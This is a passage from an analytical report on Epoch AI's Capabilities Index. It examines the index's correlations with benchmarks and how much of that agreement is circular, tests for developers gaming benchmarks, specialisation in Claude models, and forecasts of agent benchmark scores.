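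If the relation between index and horizon stayed the same, the horizons of Anthropic's models would now double in about half the time they took before October 2025. Extending Anthropic's older trend by date would then underestimate those horizons. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. If so, Anthropic's index could rise much faster while the frontier advanced at the same pace as before, and date-based forecasts for the leading models could remain as accurate as they were.

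## Does the index agree with other benchmarks and outcomes?

AI models with a high ECI do well on nearly every benchmark, but most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that Epoch AI uses to compute the index. There are fewer comparisons with material outside the index, and the ECI agrees only moderately with one forecasting test. There is almost no evidence on outcomes outside testing, such as revenue or faster research.

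### How closely benchmarks agree with each other

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for a set of benchmarks in its database in which every pair had at least five models in common. It used ranks because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, which makes the relation between two benchmarks curved. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different ones.

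Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its account of the method, where it also swaps the correlations for benchmark pairs within and across categories. Its newsletter version also gives 15 benchmarks, and it reports the higher correlation within categories, which is more plausible.

The correlations also depend on how widely the models' release dates are spread. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks the spread of release dates helps explain why METR's horizons and FrontierMath correlate so highly with other benchmarks even though current models differ on them.

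The ECI itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96.

### How much of the 0.90 is circular?

Epoch AI says that a high figure is to be expected, because the ECI uses each of these benchmarks as an input. A simple average shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an index averages k benchmarks with equal weight, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r. The index's correlation with one of its own benchmarks is:

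√((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

If the average leaves that benchmark out, the correlation is:

r × √((k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2) × r))

With r at 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found, the formulas give:

| Benchmarks in the average | Correlation with a benchmark it includes | Correlation when it leaves that benchmark out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Circularity therefore adds between 0.02 and 0.09 to the correlation in this simplified case, and most of the agreement would remain without it. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect measure of the ability that all the benchmarks share would correlate at only √0.73, or 0.85, with any one of them. The observed 0.90 is higher, which is a sign that the index agrees with the benchmarks partly because it is built from them. This comparison is approximate, because the ECI is not a plain average and the median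 of many correlations need not follow these formulas exactly.

To remove the problem, one could delete every score on the target benchmark, refit the index to the remaining scores, and correlate the new capability estimates with the deleted scores. This would take little computing time, since the original least-squares fit by Ho and colleagues took several seconds at most. Some models would drop out because they no longer had enough scores. One would also need to delete close relatives of the target, since predicting FrontierMath's hardest tier from an index that still contains its easier tiers would be a weak test.

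The launch version of the index did not include METR's results, as Epoch AI confirmed in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so comparing it with METR's horizons does not test the index against its own inputs.

### Tests that leave a benchmark out

In one of two related checks on their own index, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated how fast capability grows. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the full estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The growth rate therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But they did not report how well each reduced index predicted the dropped scores.

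The other check was a ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the data at a time and predicts it from the rest. R² was 0.86, and the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. This is easier than predicting a whole missing benchmark, because the remaining data usually include other models' scores on the same benchmark, which indicate how hard it is.

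Two studies of other composites excluded the target benchmark entirely from the composite used to predict it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models with results on six benchmarks, including GPQA and a set of hard mathematics problems. For each benchmark, they computed the first principal component of the other five and fitted an S-shaped curve from that component to the target, using older models to fit the curve and newer ones to test it. The component predicted scores more accurately than training compute or release date did, with a typical error of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date.

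Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on newer models and on work closer to paid employment. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which also publishes the Intelligence Index. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks imitate professional or agentic work, including GDPval, a set of tasks from real occupations, and Terminal-Bench. Ninety-six configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve.

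Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks:

| Information used for the prediction | R² on the hidden professional benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 0.46 |
| One index, the mean of the other benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.81 |

The single index explains far more than release timing and scale do, which is good evidence that a composite contains information about individual models. The three factors add a little explanatory power. This improvement was statistically clear with linear methods, which fitted best, and it remained when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. However, it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

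These results probably make the index look somewhat better than it is. The other three professional benchmarks stayed in the data each time, so part of the success may come from one agent test predicting another. Zhu did not try the harder test of hiding all four at once. Zhu's index is also a plain mean of scores that one firm obtained under uniform conditions. The ECI combines incomplete scores from many sources, so it might do worse on the same test.

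### Where one number fails

The index reproduces some benchmarks much better than others. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but fell to 0.71 when Ho and colleagues included every benchmark with more than 25. Both averages are lower than the 0.86 from cross-validation, even though they were calculated on scores used in the fit. The 0.86 is higher because it pools all benchmarks, so it also reflects correct predictions that nearly every model does better on an easy benchmark than on a hard one.

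The prediction errors for Claude models follow a pattern. As described earlier, these models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, and newer models show the same tendency. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Nearly every generation scored higher on the software index than on the general ECI, and most scored lower on the mathematics index, although the mathematics gap has shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

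These separate indices do not test the ECI on new data, because Epoch AI takes the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using at least two benchmarks from the field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 has mathematics scores typical of a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index adds 34 benchmarks from outside the general index, but its difficulties come from a new fit that includes those benchmarks, so it isn't a held-out test either.

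The scaling may hide part of the Claude pattern. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each field, so neither can appear specialised. If every Claude model were really 4 points better at software than in general, and GPT-5 were equally good at both, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 would stretch the software scale. A Claude model with a general ECI of 140 would get 142.5 for software instead of 144, and an unspecialised model with the same general ECI would get 137.5 instead of 140, making it look weak at software.

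### The second component and software task length

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analyzed the ECI data to show in more detail what a single number leaves out. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar cases. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, and the benchmarks that mattered most all had positive weights of similar size.

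The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce when Burnham compared it with components of random data of the same shape (parallel analysis). But its weights form a sensible pattern. The largest positive weights are on tests where a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) and a factory-building game. The largest negative weights are on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 lowest.

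METR's tasks are mostly agentic software work, so a model's position on such a dimension could affect its horizon even when its ECI stays the same. A regression could allow for this with a second predictor:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × ECI + c × (software ECI − general ECI)

If c is zero, the general index is enough to predict the horizon. If c equals b, only software ability matters, and at 4.5 points per doubling, a model that is 3 points better at software than in general would have a horizon 1.6 times as long as its ECI predicts. This is about the size of the typical error in the regressions, so a modest specialisation could explain much of the scatter.

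There are some hints of this in the data. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost exactly the same ECI, but METR measured a horizon 1.5 times as long for the Claude model on TH1.1. Both Claude models in the six-model example were also above the line. However, the effect is not consistent, because Anthropic's models tended to have slightly shorter horizons than the fitted line predicted in the February 2026 forecast. The estimate of c from 26 models is also rough, because a software ECI can rest on as few as two benchmarks.

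Burnham describes two possible reasons why the first component dominates. In the "deep" case, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, though Burnham regards the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent case.

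If the abilities are separate, the relation between ECI and task length depends on how developers divide their effort. A company that moved most of its training from mathematics to software could lengthen its models' horizons while their ECI hardly changed. A line fitted to earlier models would then underestimate the new models' horizons.

Adding more dimensions to the index is difficult with the available data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, but only 6% of the possible scores exist, too few to determine a single solution. The fit therefore needs extra assumptions, including an expectation that later releases in a model family improve on earlier ones. This expectation builds some progress into the results, which makes the index less suitable for measuring progress. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. According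 to Zhu, previous studies found between one and eight, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding more.

### Have developers gamed the benchmarks?

A developer can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it more capable in general. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing benchmarks into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published its own model's score on it. SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond are in this group, whereas GeoBench and WeirdML (which also showed no acceleration) are not.

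To keep the two groups about equally hard, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimised-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated every model's capability from each group separately. Because separate fits have separate scales, they put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor for each comparison. They repeated this with different anchors and averaged the results. They report 19 benchmarks but 20 anchors.

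Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for group. That is about 2.9 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the frontier. In their formula, this difference would make the predicted time horizon 1.6 times as long.

Ho and colleagues then checked how often a gap like this arises by chance. For each anchor, they randomly divided the other benchmarks 100 times and measured the gap between the two groups. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so a random division often produced a gap at least as large. They concluded that the results were not statistically significant evidence of gaming.

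The test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, so it doesn't show that developers are not gaming benchmarks. If the random gaps are roughly normal and the test is one-sided, a p-value of 0.22 puts the observed gap of 0.12 units at 0.77 standard errors. The standard error is then about 0.16 units, and a 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.42. The upper limit is equivalent to nine months of progress. If the true gap were 0.12, a test this noisy would be significant at the 5% level only about one time in five.

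The test also cannot detect gaming that affects all models equally. If every developer trained on leaked questions and every model's score rose from about 50% to 62%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and the models' estimated capabilities would stay almost the same. Because the test averages over all models, it could also miss a large effect in a few. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far these models are behind the leading commercial ones.

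A positive gap would not prove gaming either, because selective reporting alone could raise results on the benchmarks that developers choose to publish.

Gaming may distort a composite's measure of how fast models are improving more than it distorts their ranking. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions that leaked into training data) hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6.

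### Other composites and outside benchmarks

If two indices use different benchmarks and formulas but rank models alike, the ranking does not depend much on either index's design. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six other measures on 20 models. The rank correlations range from 0.75 for the public votes of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond and for Artificial Analysis's own coding index. The ECI is one of the six measures, so its correlation lies in that range.

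Release date was also one of the six, so its correlation with the Intelligence Index was at least 0.75. An ECI correlation near the bottom of the range would therefore be unimpressive. The two composites also share some benchmarks, since Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both use GPQA Diamond and versions of Terminal-Bench.

Removing the shared benchmarks would make little difference. If two indices each average ten different benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73, the two indices will have a correlation of 0.96. If they share three of the ten, the correlation will be 0.98. Averaging removes most of the variation specific to each benchmark, so almost any two broad composites will agree. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from correlations between single benchmarks.

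Ratings from public votes would be a better check on the ECI, because they are based on people's preferences rather than graded answers. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the index, which needs scores between 0 and 1. Pimpale and colleagues compared their own composite, the first principal component, with Chatbot Arena ratings and found an R² of 0.74, or a correlation of 0.86. That agreement is not circular, but much of it may be due to release dates, since both measures rose almost linearly over time among the best models.

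The ECI agrees only moderately with *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models predict events in a simulated world. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. At one forecast horizon, the rank correlation with the ECI was 0.55 across 31 models, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.76. The relation is therefore probably real but much weaker than the 0.90 for the ECI's own inputs.

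Burnham proposed a similar test for deciding between the deep and contingent cases, which was to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and check whether its scores follow general capability. A correlation of 0.55 fits either case, because noise in the forecasting scores would also lower it. Burnham adds that such a test is difficult because the training data are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model, and because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

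### An early attempt to forecast agent benchmarks

Before the ECI existed, Pimpale and colleagues used a general capability measure to forecast scores on specific agent benchmarks. They used a straight line to predict the best models' general capability from their release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert capability into a benchmark score. In tests on past data, the typical error was 0.082 when they measured capability with a principal component and 0.095 when they used Chatbot Arena's Elo rating, compared with 0.125 when they predicted scores directly from release date.

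The middle step probably helps because the method can use every model to fit the curve from capability to score, but only a few record-setting models to estimate the trend over time. The step adds no information about a particular new model, since all three versions start from the release date alone.

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for the actual forecasts because nearly all leading models had a rating. Where they could, they made both a low forecast, which assumed a simple agent program, and a high forecast, which was based on the best published results. Those results often came from software written for the specific benchmark.

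| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | – |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified seems to have been slightly too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9%, about six points below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had worried about forecasting too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecast may have been too high because their curve assumed a maximum of 100%, although faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below that. Checking the low forecast would require running the same simple agent program on the models of early 2026, because that program's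 scores were far below the best published ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the best public system using the same model.

They expected RE-Bench scores to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, but with a wide 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Outcomes outside testing

GDPval is the closest thing to a real-world criterion in these studies, and a simple composite predicts it fairly well. But GDPval is still a benchmark, with fixed tasks and a scoring procedure, and Zhu points out that the results leave open whether the scores predict performance on independently assessed professional work. In the most similar study Zhu cites, Wan and colleagues tested whether occupation-specific benchmarks predict GDPval better than generic ones. The occupation-specific benchmarks did at least as well in most comparisons, but the study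 had only ten models and also used one benchmark to predict another.

Revenue matters in its own right, but it is hard to compare with the ECI. It is measured for a company rather than a single model, and it also depends on prices, marketing and existing customers. Revenue and ECI scores have both risen steeply since 2023, so a high correlation between them would be almost inevitable and only weak evidence that the index is valid. A more informative test would compare models released within a few weeks of each other at similar prices, to see whether customers moved their spending to the one with the higher ECI.

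Research speed-up would be easier to interpret. A study could randomly assign researchers models with different ECI values and measure how long they take to finish comparable projects. Random assignment would separate the model's effect from the effects of the date and of who chooses to use it. None of the studies described here does this for the ECI.

The ECI's agreement with time horizons cannot replace such tests. The ECI has a correlation of 0.94 with the log horizon in the sample of 26 models. If the log horizon had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) with some measure of useful work, the ECI's own correlation with that measure could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.90. The small test on METR's own code repositories is too limited to provide a measured figure in place of the 0.7.
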